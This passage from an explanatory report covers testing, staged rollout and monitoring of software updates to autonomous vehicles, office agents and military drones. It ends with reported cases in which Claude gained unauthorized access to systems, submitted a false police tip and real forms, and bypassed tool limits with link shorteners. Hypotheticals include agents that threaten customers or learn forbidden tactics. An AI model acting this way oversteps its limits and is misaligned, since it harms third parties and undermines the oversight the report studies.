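Some harms also take time to appear. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) point out that an update can change when outcomes arrive as well as how many there are. Customers might complain to a new office agent within a day but to the old one after two weeks, so the new version would look worse on day three even if the final totals were equal. Their method estimates how many outcomes each version would have produced by today if everyone had received it, with error limits that remain valid even if the operator checks the results constantly. It does not predict future outcomes, so the operator still has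 to wait for slow harms.

Other work reduces the extra data needed when results are checked early. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) proposes using the data so far to predict the result an ordinary test would give at its planned sample size. The 2022 paper on linear models shortens canaries by adjusting for known differences between users.

### Wider cohorts and full release

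A wider release can reveal tactics that depend on several updated units meeting. If 1 percent of a robotaxi fleet has the update and its cars meet at random, only 1 in 10,000 encounters between them involves two updated cars. This rises to 1 in 100 when 10 percent of the fleet has the update, and to 1 in 4 at 50 percent. A standoff in which two updated cars each wait for the other to move might therefore never occur during the canary release but block a street every day after full release.

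Each cohort should add new conditions, such as another city or an older camera, as well as more vehicles. The operator should wait long enough between cohorts for complaints and delayed harms to appear. It should stop the release if an unsanctioned tactic appears in one region, even when the fleet-wide average looks normal.

Once the whole fleet has the update, the operator no longer has a comparison group. If the number of hard stops then rises, the cause could be the update or a week of rain. The operator can preserve the comparison by keeping the old version on a few percent of the fleet for another month, if that version is safe enough to keep running.

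### Knight Capital's mixed versions

Staging the installation doesn't help if the new behavior starts everywhere at once. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight was updating an automated router that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange program due to begin that day. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, and never retested whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

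Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. When flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending new orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

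Installing the update in stages over five days gave little protection, because the program that used the flag had not started. Knight could have sent one flagged order through each server first, or accepted flagged orders from only one customer for an hour. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled," but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

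Knight then made the problem worse by rolling back the update. It removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers while orders were still arriving with the flag, so the old code on those servers switched on Power Peg too. A rollback has to restore the old inputs and settings along with the old software. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

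During a staged release, the fleet runs mixed versions, often for weeks, so testers should check how the old version handles messages, maps and settings meant for the new one. The operator should also have each unit report which version it is running, because an installation list would have wrongly shown Knight's eighth server as updated.

### CrowdStrike's update to everyone at once

Twelve years after Knight's failure, CrowdStrike released only some kinds of updates in stages. Its Falcon software protects computers from attackers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of Falcon went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of files describing new attack techniques, because it wanted them to reach customers quickly.

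On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the program to check a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of the list. The mismatch had existed since February. The test files and four earlier files in service had not exposed it because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it.

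CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, a figure that KL and colleagues cite. The withdrawal protected computers that had been offline but did not repair those that had already crashed, many of which technicians had to fix by hand. About 99 percent of the Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days later.

Releasing the file to a few hundred computers for ten minutes would probably have revealed this fault, because affected computers crashed soon after receiving it. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage, followed by releases to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each stage. It also lets customers decide when to accept these files. The case strongly supports putting data and settings through the same stages as code, but it is much weaker evidence that a short canary would find a tactic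 that appears once in 10,000 trips.

### What civil rules require

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to road vehicles in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, track software versions, and assess whether an update affects any function that regulators have approved. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarizes a proposed guide to the regulation, which describes how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits. These rules make updates traceable, but they don't require a canary release or a behavioral diff, so a manufacturer could comply and still release an update that introduces a new tactic.

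UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and keep monitoring vehicles after release, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

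Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A parallel global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own rules. The United States does not require federal approval of an update like Waymo's before release. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on monitoring and improvement after deployment.

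Regulators disagree about how to treat retraining. A UN draft summarized by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company develops and changes its AI, partly to avoid approving every model update, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. The Dutch approach would allow faster fixes, but it relies on the company's own process to catch behavior that a separate approval might have caught.

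Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, it could retrain a scan-reading program on images from another scanner and release the new version if it met the agreed accuracy.

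A robotaxi regulator could use the same idea, with a plan that lists the permitted changes and the required series of stages. Such a plan would work best for narrow changes with measurable results. Waymo's August 2025 change to traffic prediction might have fitted a broadly worded plan, and catching the school bus fault would then have depended on whether the agreed tests included a school bus.

### The cost of waiting

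Slow releases can do harm too, because vehicles that are waiting for an update keep the faults it would fix. Suppose the old version makes six dangerous maneuvers a week across the fleet, and an update eliminates them. If the operator spends a week each at 1, 10 and 50 percent, the cars still on the old version will make

6 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 14

dangerous maneuvers that an immediate release would have prevented.

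Suppose that one such update in 20 introduces the tactic from the earlier example, and that after an immediate release the operator would need three weeks to recognize and remove it. The tactic would occur about 75 times in that time. Even if the operator caught it at the first occurrence during a staged release, which is optimistic, staging would prevent an average of only 74 / 20, or about 3.7, occurrences per update. The three-week schedule is therefore worthwhile only if each occurrence is at least about four times as serious as one of the old maneuvers.

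A faster schedule can do better than either. With one day at each stage, the delay accounts for about two maneuvers instead of 14. The tactic still has an 89 percent chance of appearing before full release, so staging prevents about 3.3 occurrences on average. An operator can replace the invented figure of 1 in 20 with the share of its own past updates that caused trouble.

Long stages also slow down later updates. A developer that releases an update every week and takes four weeks to roll out each one will have several versions in service at once, making it harder to tell which version caused a problem.

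Security fixes are the strongest case for a fast release, because attackers can study a fix sent to the canary group, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack systems that don't have it yet. An operator can leave all other changes out of the release and shorten the stages to minutes or hours, which is long enough to catch crashes like CrowdStrike's, then watch for rarer effects after full release. Alternatively, the operator can switch off the vulnerable feature while a longer canary runs.

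### Small fleets and units out of contact

A unit whose 20 drones fly a total of 40 missions a week can't rely on a canary release to reveal rare tactics. Even with the whole fleet on the new version, it would need 750 weeks, or more than 14 years, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a tactic that occurs once in 10,000 missions. The unit can still start with one drone on low-risk missions, which would reveal frequent faults, but it depends on simulation, staged encounters and other operators' experience to find rare ones.

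A developer with many small operators can update their systems in turn and pool the results. Operators may prefer to let others go first, as CrowdStrike's customers could with new versions of its program, but if they all wait, nobody finds the faults. The developer could offer a lower price or closer support to operators who volunteer to go first.

An underwater vehicle or a drone under radio jamming may be unable to report a fault or receive a rollback. Meta's engineers can specify what a check should do when data is missing, and that choice matters more for units like these. If the operator counts silent units as healthy, an update that disables the radio will appear to have no faults. The operator should install updates only when it can recover the unit, keep the previous version on board, and give the unit a simple rule for returning to that version, such as after two failed self-tests.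 This rule will detect malfunctions more readily than unsanctioned tactics, since a system that does its task efficiently in a forbidden way may pass every self-test.

### When rollback restores a known flaw

Rolling back is harder to justify when the update repaired a fault in the old version. Suppose the new version of a delivery robot blocks wheelchair ramps 25 times a week, while the old one occasionally fails to see a child. Blocking ramps is unsanctioned, but returning to the old version would probably be worse. The operator could keep the new version and bar the robots from streets with ramps, or stop deliveries until it has a fix, as Waymo did with freeway trips.

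The operator should make this choice before release, while nobody is under pressure, and rehearse the rollback on a few units. The rehearsal should include records and settings that the new version has changed, since the old version may not be able to read them. Some actions can't be reversed. If an office agent has already threatened customers with lawsuits, restoring its old instructions will stop new threats, but a person will have to write to the customers.

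## What do military rules require when a fielded weapon's software changes?

US weapons policy is more specific about testing software updates than civil rules, which leave manufacturers to decide most of what to test. After a change to an autonomous weapon's software, testers must look for "operating states" that the old version did not have. This requirement comes close to comparing the behavior of the two versions, but it is hard to apply to a neural network.

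The US military tests weapons in two main ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification while the design can still be changed. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, often against other troops playing the enemy. The first full round of operational testing, called initial operational test and evaluation, normally comes before the Pentagon buys a major weapon in quantity. An independent Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing of selected programs, and much of the policy on updates depends on its decisions.

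### Testing after a change

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which should attack only targets that a person has selected. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, so the Army could update a scout drone without following these rules, even if other units use the drone's pictures to decide where to fire.

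After initial operational testing, testers must check that a weapon's critical safety features still work after any further change. They must use the best methods the department has, with automated tools such as simulation where feasible, and identify any new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system." If an update adds or revises a state, testers must test how the weapon behaves in that state, as DOT&E directs. If the update changes the state transition matrix, which describes the system's ability to move from one state to another, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing.

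Suppose a patrol drone has four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. An update adds a fifth, in which the drone lands on a roof and waits. Testers would have to find out how it behaves while waiting, for instance when a child walks up to it. Another update might add no states but let the drone go directly from searching to attacking. That would change the state transition matrix, so DOT&E could order a full retest.

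Some unsanctioned tactics would pass these checks. Suppose a retrained version of the drone has learned to fly close behind civilian trucks because defenders hold their fire there. A commander who ordered this would be breaking the law of war. Yet the drone's abort command, geographic limits and target checks all still work, so no safety feature has degraded. The drone is also still "searching", so it has entered no new state. The directive does require testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," which would include following the trucks, but that phrase appears in the general paragraph on testing, not in the paragraph on later changes.

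### How the 2012 version differed

The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly mentioned regression testing and was stricter in some ways.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A regression test, automated where feasible | Best available methods, automated where feasible |
| What testers must identify | New operating states and changes in the transition matrix | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
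| A new or revised state | Must undergo testing | Undergoes further testing as DOT&E directs |
| A changed transition matrix | May require a whole-system retest, as DOT&E directs | The same |

An ordinary regression test would find a new operating state only if somebody had already thought to test for it. The 2012 wording therefore required regression testing to serve as a behavioral diff. Under the 2023 wording, testers can choose simulation searches and version comparisons, which are better suited to finding new states.

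The newer text also gives DOT&E more discretion over testing. The 2012 text required testing for every new or revised state, whether or not the office ordered it. A well-staffed office could now skip pointless tests and concentrate on dangerous states, but an overloaded one might order very few tests.

In other respects the 2023 version is more demanding. It added a duty to monitor fielded weapons for changes in their design or surroundings that call for new tests. Tests of AI-enabled weapons must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them on new data. A fast update may be the only remedy if an enemy starts using a new decoy or a weapon behaves in a way nobody intended, but the ability to update quickly also means more updates to test.

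### When a changed weapon needs new approval

In a process separate from testing, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. An updated version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

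Replacing a handwritten rule for choosing targets with a neural network would probably meet that test, while retraining a network on more pictures of the same vehicles probably would not. Many updates fall between these cases, and whether they meet the test depends partly on how broadly the original approval was worded. An approval to "attack armored vehicles in open country" covers more future versions than one that names a model of tank and a type of terrain, so a program that expects frequent updates has a reason to ask for the broader one.

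The size of a code change is also a poor guide to how much the weapon's behavior has changed. A one-line edit to a reward function can alter behavior more than a complete rewrite meant only to make the software run faster. Officials would therefore need to see how the two versions' behavior differs before they could tell whether the new one requires their review.

Some weapons are exempt from senior review but must still meet the rules on testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. An update can move a weapon out of these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person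 made the final decision to attack. If a software setting enforces that arrangement, changing the setting could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Commanders need approval to modify a weapon in this way, but they can only seek it if someone notices that the update would have this effect.

Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks. The directive would allow a semi-autonomous weapon to do this. But by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

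Suppose the drones used to stop searching when a formation broke apart, but an update makes them better at recognizing individual tanks, so they now keep searching. The contractor could call this improved tracking, while a lawyer might call it a new autonomous mode that nobody approved. The directive does not settle which description is right.

The software that changes may run outside the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, an update to that software could direct a drone to different targets while the drone's own software and approval stayed the same.

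The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but another part of the directive requires legal reviews, so the legal review is probably still required after a waiver.

### The operational test manual

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, sets out procedures for operational tests of AI. It calls for testing to keep pace with changes to an AI model and to continue after fielding. Testers must evaluate the effects of deliberate updates and of model drift, a gradual change in performance.

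The manual leaves the conditions for a retest to each program manager, who must write a plan stating what will trigger new operational tests. This is sensible because a missile interceptor and a supply robot need different triggers. But program managers are also responsible for cost and schedule, and a vague trigger such as "a major change in performance" makes it easier to skip a retest and save money and time. A better trigger would be easy for an outsider to check. For example, the plan might require a retest after any change in model weights, or whenever the people supervising the weapon reject twice as many of its proposed targets as before the update.

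The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test cases that they never share with the developer, which limits the tuning that can make a regression suite look better than it is. The set should include both unfamiliar situations and ones resembling the training data, and it should grow over time. Testers must also consider that compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may change its behavior, even if nobody intended it to.

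Several other provisions would help reveal a new tactic. The manual includes a measure of how often a system performs unintended tasks. It also lists differential testing among the advanced methods testers can use. This method compares similar programs and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. Test organizations must document unexpected outcomes and support monitoring of systems in service, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

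If the military updated a drone because the enemy had learned to jam it, returning to the earlier software would make the drone vulnerable to that jamming again. It may be better to keep flying the new version but prevent it from firing without a person's approval.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as pictures marked "truck" or "tank." It does not cover reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced methods, which it leaves for a later revision, once test procedures for them mature.

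The procedures therefore suit a vision model that identifies vehicles, but they do not cover a flight policy trained by trial and error or a language model that plans missions. Those systems are the most likely to develop their own tactics. The directive still applies to them when they are part of a weapon, so their owners must test for new operating states. No Pentagon manual explains how to do that in an operational test.

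The September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which recommends automated outlier search, fills some of the gap. It covers continuous testing, systems that learn, and testing after the military has accepted a system. But it is guidance, so a program can follow it loosely.

A weapon that kept learning in service would be especially difficult to test, because every mission could change the software that testers had approved. The practical solution is to let the weapon collect data but keep its weights fixed. Engineers can then retrain a copy, say once a month, and put it through the same tests as any other update.

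### What is an operating state for a neural network?

When software has handwritten modes, testers can read the list of states in the code. The patrol drone has four states with 12 possible transitions between them, and comparing the lists before and after an update might take an afternoon. A neural network has no such list, so someone has to decide what counts as a state, and the directive's definition is broad enough to allow almost any answer.

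The narrowest reading of "state" counts only the named modes. A retrained network then never produces a new state, because a drone that searches differently is still "searching", so the rule would have no effect on retraining. The broadest reading includes everything happening inside the network. Even a small network with 1,000 units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 302 digits. Almost every moment of every flight would then be a new state, with or without an update, which would make the rule impossible to follow.

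A workable list lies somewhere between, and the rules that the weapon has to obey are a good place to find it. For the patrol drone, testers might record:

- which of the four modes it is in;
- whether a person has approved its target;
- whether civilians are within 50 meters;
- whether it is inside its authorized area;
- whether its radio link is working.

The last four have two values each, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states and 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible moves. A program can easily count those in simulation.

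Even this list would not be enough to expose the drone that hides behind trucks. The old version sometimes passed a truck while searching, so "searching with civilians nearby" is an old state, and so are the moves into and out of it. The new version spends more of its search in that state, perhaps 30 percent instead of 2 percent. The directive defines the transition matrix by a system's *ability* to move between states. A table of abilities contains only "can" and "cannot," so it would be the same for both versions. Testers need to record how often each move happens and how long the system stays in each state. The directive allows this, but a contractor could meet its literal wording without doing it.

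A retrained network may also act slightly differently in every state, so testers could reasonably call all 64 "revised." Ruling out a fault that appears in one run in ten takes 29 clean runs per state, for a total of 1,856. A simulator could probably finish these in a day or two, but a unit flying 40 missions a week would need about 46 weeks, even if it could produce each state on demand. Testers would therefore have to simulate most states and fly only those where a mistake could kill someone.

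The directive also gives no official the specific job of listing the states, though the military departments must carry out the tests and DOT&E directs what follows. The contractor knows the software best, but each new state it reports may lead to more tests and delay delivery. Government testers are more independent but may not have the model. To help them, the manual has test organizations seek contract terms that give access to trained models, training data and the developer's records of each version.

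It would probably be safest for government testers to choose the variables before they see the update. The contractor would then state which frequencies it expects to change, and a program would calculate the matrices for both versions from the same simulated missions. A person would review any large change that the contractor didn't predict.

### Rapid retesting on the X-62A

The best public example of testing that keeps pace with software changes is the X-62A, a modified F-16 in which the Air Force and DARPA began flying AI pilots in December 2022. The team revised the flight-critical software repeatedly over 21 test flights in less than a year. By September 2023 the aircraft was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Safety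 pilots on board could take control, but did not need to during the dogfights.

The 21 flights show that a team can change flight-critical software every couple of weeks without losing an aircraft, but they are weaker evidence about any one version. If all 21 had used the same software and none had shown a dangerous tactic, the team could have ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, any such tactic that appears on more than about 13 percent of flights. If each flight used a new version, one clean flight per version rules out only a tactic that appears on more than 95 percent of flights. Ruling out a tactic that appears on one flight in ten would take 29 clean flights per version, or 609 flights for 21 versions.

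Confidence in each new version therefore had to come mostly from simulation, the aircraft's built-in safety limits and the people on board. A drone unit could also use simulation and built-in safety limits, but it usually couldn't put people on board or match the close cooperation between the people who wrote the software and the people who tested it.

The X-62A also fell outside most of the rules described here. It is a test aircraft, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments. Its AI pilots learned partly through reinforcement learning, which the manual does not cover. The Pentagon has not published a comparable account of retesting for an autonomous weapon in service, so it is hard to know whether anyone has fully followed the operating-state rule.

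### Pressure to field weapons faster

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aimed to have vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A month is enough for regression tests and an automated comparison with the old model, but it leaves very little time to observe the model over weeks of realistic use by troops.

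Hegseth also ordered the department on January 9 to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March the Pentagon acted against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If a vendor's own limits no longer apply, only the law and the military's rules determine which behaviors are unsanctioned, so gaps in those rules matter more.

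The office that would direct retesting, DOT&E, has shrunk. Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Bertuca (2025), in *Senate defense committee seeks review of Hegseth's cuts to independent weapons testers*, puts the cut at more than half the staff. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery.

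A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result.

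If 100 autonomous weapons each received one update a month, DOT&E would have 1,200 changes a year to consider, or about 26 for each of its 46 people, on top of their work on new weapons. DOT&E does not oversee every program, which reduces its workload but leaves many updates without an outside check. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route to fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directive's testing rules apply to weapons on and off the list, but it is unclear who would order tests of a new operating state in a weapon that DOT&E doesn't oversee.

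The directive makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons, but this office is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

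Updates will probably become more frequent too. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. If AI tools let a contractor rewrite a weapon's software in days, testing will take up a larger share of the time between versions, and managers in a hurry will look for ways to shorten it.

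### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment of AI. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Those methods could eventually fill the gap the 2024 manual leaves for generative AI.

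One clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help operators, because a vendor could no longer replace a model overnight and leave a squadron to discover the difference on a mission. But the approval is only as reliable as the testing it is based on, and the clause could also delay a vendor that needs to withdraw a dangerous version. OpenAI began rolling back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. A military vendor would need the government's consent before doing the same, so contracts should state who can give it outside working hours.

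Faster fielding is easier to justify for weapons than for most other systems because an enemy is trying to defeat them. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones and jamming methods within weeks. If approving an update takes six months, the drone may be useless by the time the update arrives, and soldiers may die doing its job. Another argument in the memorandum is that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but that is a stronger reason to test faster than to test less.

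Faster testing seems possible. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which test complex products repeatedly as they develop them. It found that wider use of those practices could improve weapons testing and speed up acquisition, and it made 13 recommendations. The X-62A flights also suggest that testing can be faster. Both examples depend on skilled testers and good simulators, so they give little support to cutting testing staff.

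A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth, arguing that an update to the directive that weakened safeguards would raise the risk of mistaken attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians. He also warned that a country hosting US forces might restrict or end access to its bases and airspace if an American weapon killed civilians there. An enemy could therefore have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

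That last objection is the most relevant to updates, because an enemy who discovers what triggers a rare tactic can cause an incident when it would do the most damage. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against this kind of manipulation, and whether the group then responsible for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The rewrite he objected to did not yet exist, and it could in principle make testing stricter. Even so, 90 days was a short time to study how each change would affect the risks he listed.

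The deadline passed on September 3. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published a rewritten directive, so the January 2023 version remains in force unless officials have signed a replacement without releasing it. The manual and the guidebook refer to that version and would also need revision if the rewrite changed its terms.

Revising the Pentagon's rules could settle several of the problems described above. Just Security argues for tighter definitions, particularly of a "specific target group," but not an overhaul. For updates, the most useful change would be to define "operating state" in a way that works for neural networks and to require a comparison of how often each software version enters each state. The Pentagon could also restore the 2012 requirement to test every new state and name the official who must list those states.

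The rewrite may also have to cover a new organization. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to start operating a single command for drones and other uncrewed systems by October 1, 2027. Officials are asking Congress to give it some of a military service's powers. The 2023 directive makes the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for testing updates. If the new command can buy and modify its own drones, someone will have to decide whether it also tests them.

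### Britain's rules and Article 36

Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI across the armed forces and the ministry, including weapons, and apply throughout a system's life. Defence organizations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for whether their AI meets the ministry's ethical principles.

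The British approach has the advantage over the operating-state rule of giving a named person a reason to ask what an update has changed, but that person still needs testers who can answer. A senior officer who receives a report showing better accuracy and no failed tests would be in much the same position as OpenAI's managers before they released GPT-4o.

Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the 2023 directive requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version required legal reviews without mentioning modifications.

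Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, doesn't mention modifications. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross says a state should review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function. That clearly covers an update that lets a surveillance drone attack. It is less clear whether it covers routine retraining that changes how the drone performs the same function. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm the lawyers, so a state needs a way to choose which updates they review. A list of behavioral differences between the old and new versions would be a better basis for that choice than a list of code changes.

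The phrase "method of warfare" may matter more than "weapon" here. Flying a drone behind civilian trucks is a method of warfare, so a state that planned to adopt the tactic would have to review it and would find it unlawful. But if the drone learned the tactic during retraining, no official would have studied or adopted it, and nothing would prompt a review. Lawyers could assess the tactic only after someone noticed it and described it to them.

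## How is a new tactic noticed once the update is in service?

An operator usually notices a new tactic in service when it sees a change in its own records or receives a complaint from outside. Either way, the operator needs good logs to find out what happened and whether an update caused it.

### What the operator has to record

Every record should include the version of everything the unit was running at the time, including code, weights, prompts, settings and map data. A release number is not enough if two cars on the same release have different maps. The operator also needs the inputs, so that it can replay the event, and the actions. For an office agent, the actions are the tool calls and their results, not the agent's own summary.

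Human interventions can reveal a new tactic but are easily overlooked. Examples are a safety driver taking the wheel, a remote assistant answering a question, and a clerk canceling an email before it goes out. If clerks canceled 3 percent of an invoice agent's emails before an update and 9 percent afterwards, they have noticed something, even if none of them has reported it. A drop in cancellations should also be checked, because the agent may have improved or may have stopped asking for approval.

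No fleet can keep all of its camera footage. Operators can save full recordings around events such as hard braking, but a tactic that works may never cause such an event, so they should also keep a random sample of ordinary trips. But if a tactic occurs ten times and reviewers see 1 percent of trips, they have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed its evaluations after the fact, using a sample of transcripts (records of what the model read, wrote and did). In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this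 search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January, after the evidence had been in its logs for about seven months.

Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

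Checking that a search finds the four known cases is useful, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The first scan also suited this problem because internet access leaves an obvious trace. A filter for an office agent that has started to pressure customers would be much harder to write.

### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders can report a tactic only if they notice it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police had the evidence in their records without knowing it. Detecting and reporting the tip took 81 days, with Anthropic telling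 the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. The company says the cases it found had minimal impact. Most were what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the models also filed visa forms.

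Anthropic's account is about detection, and Anthropic does not attribute the tactic to an update. A persistent tactic that came from an update would have been just as hard to notice, because submitting a form is an ordinary action for an agent that uses the web, and the log would show a successfully completed task. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

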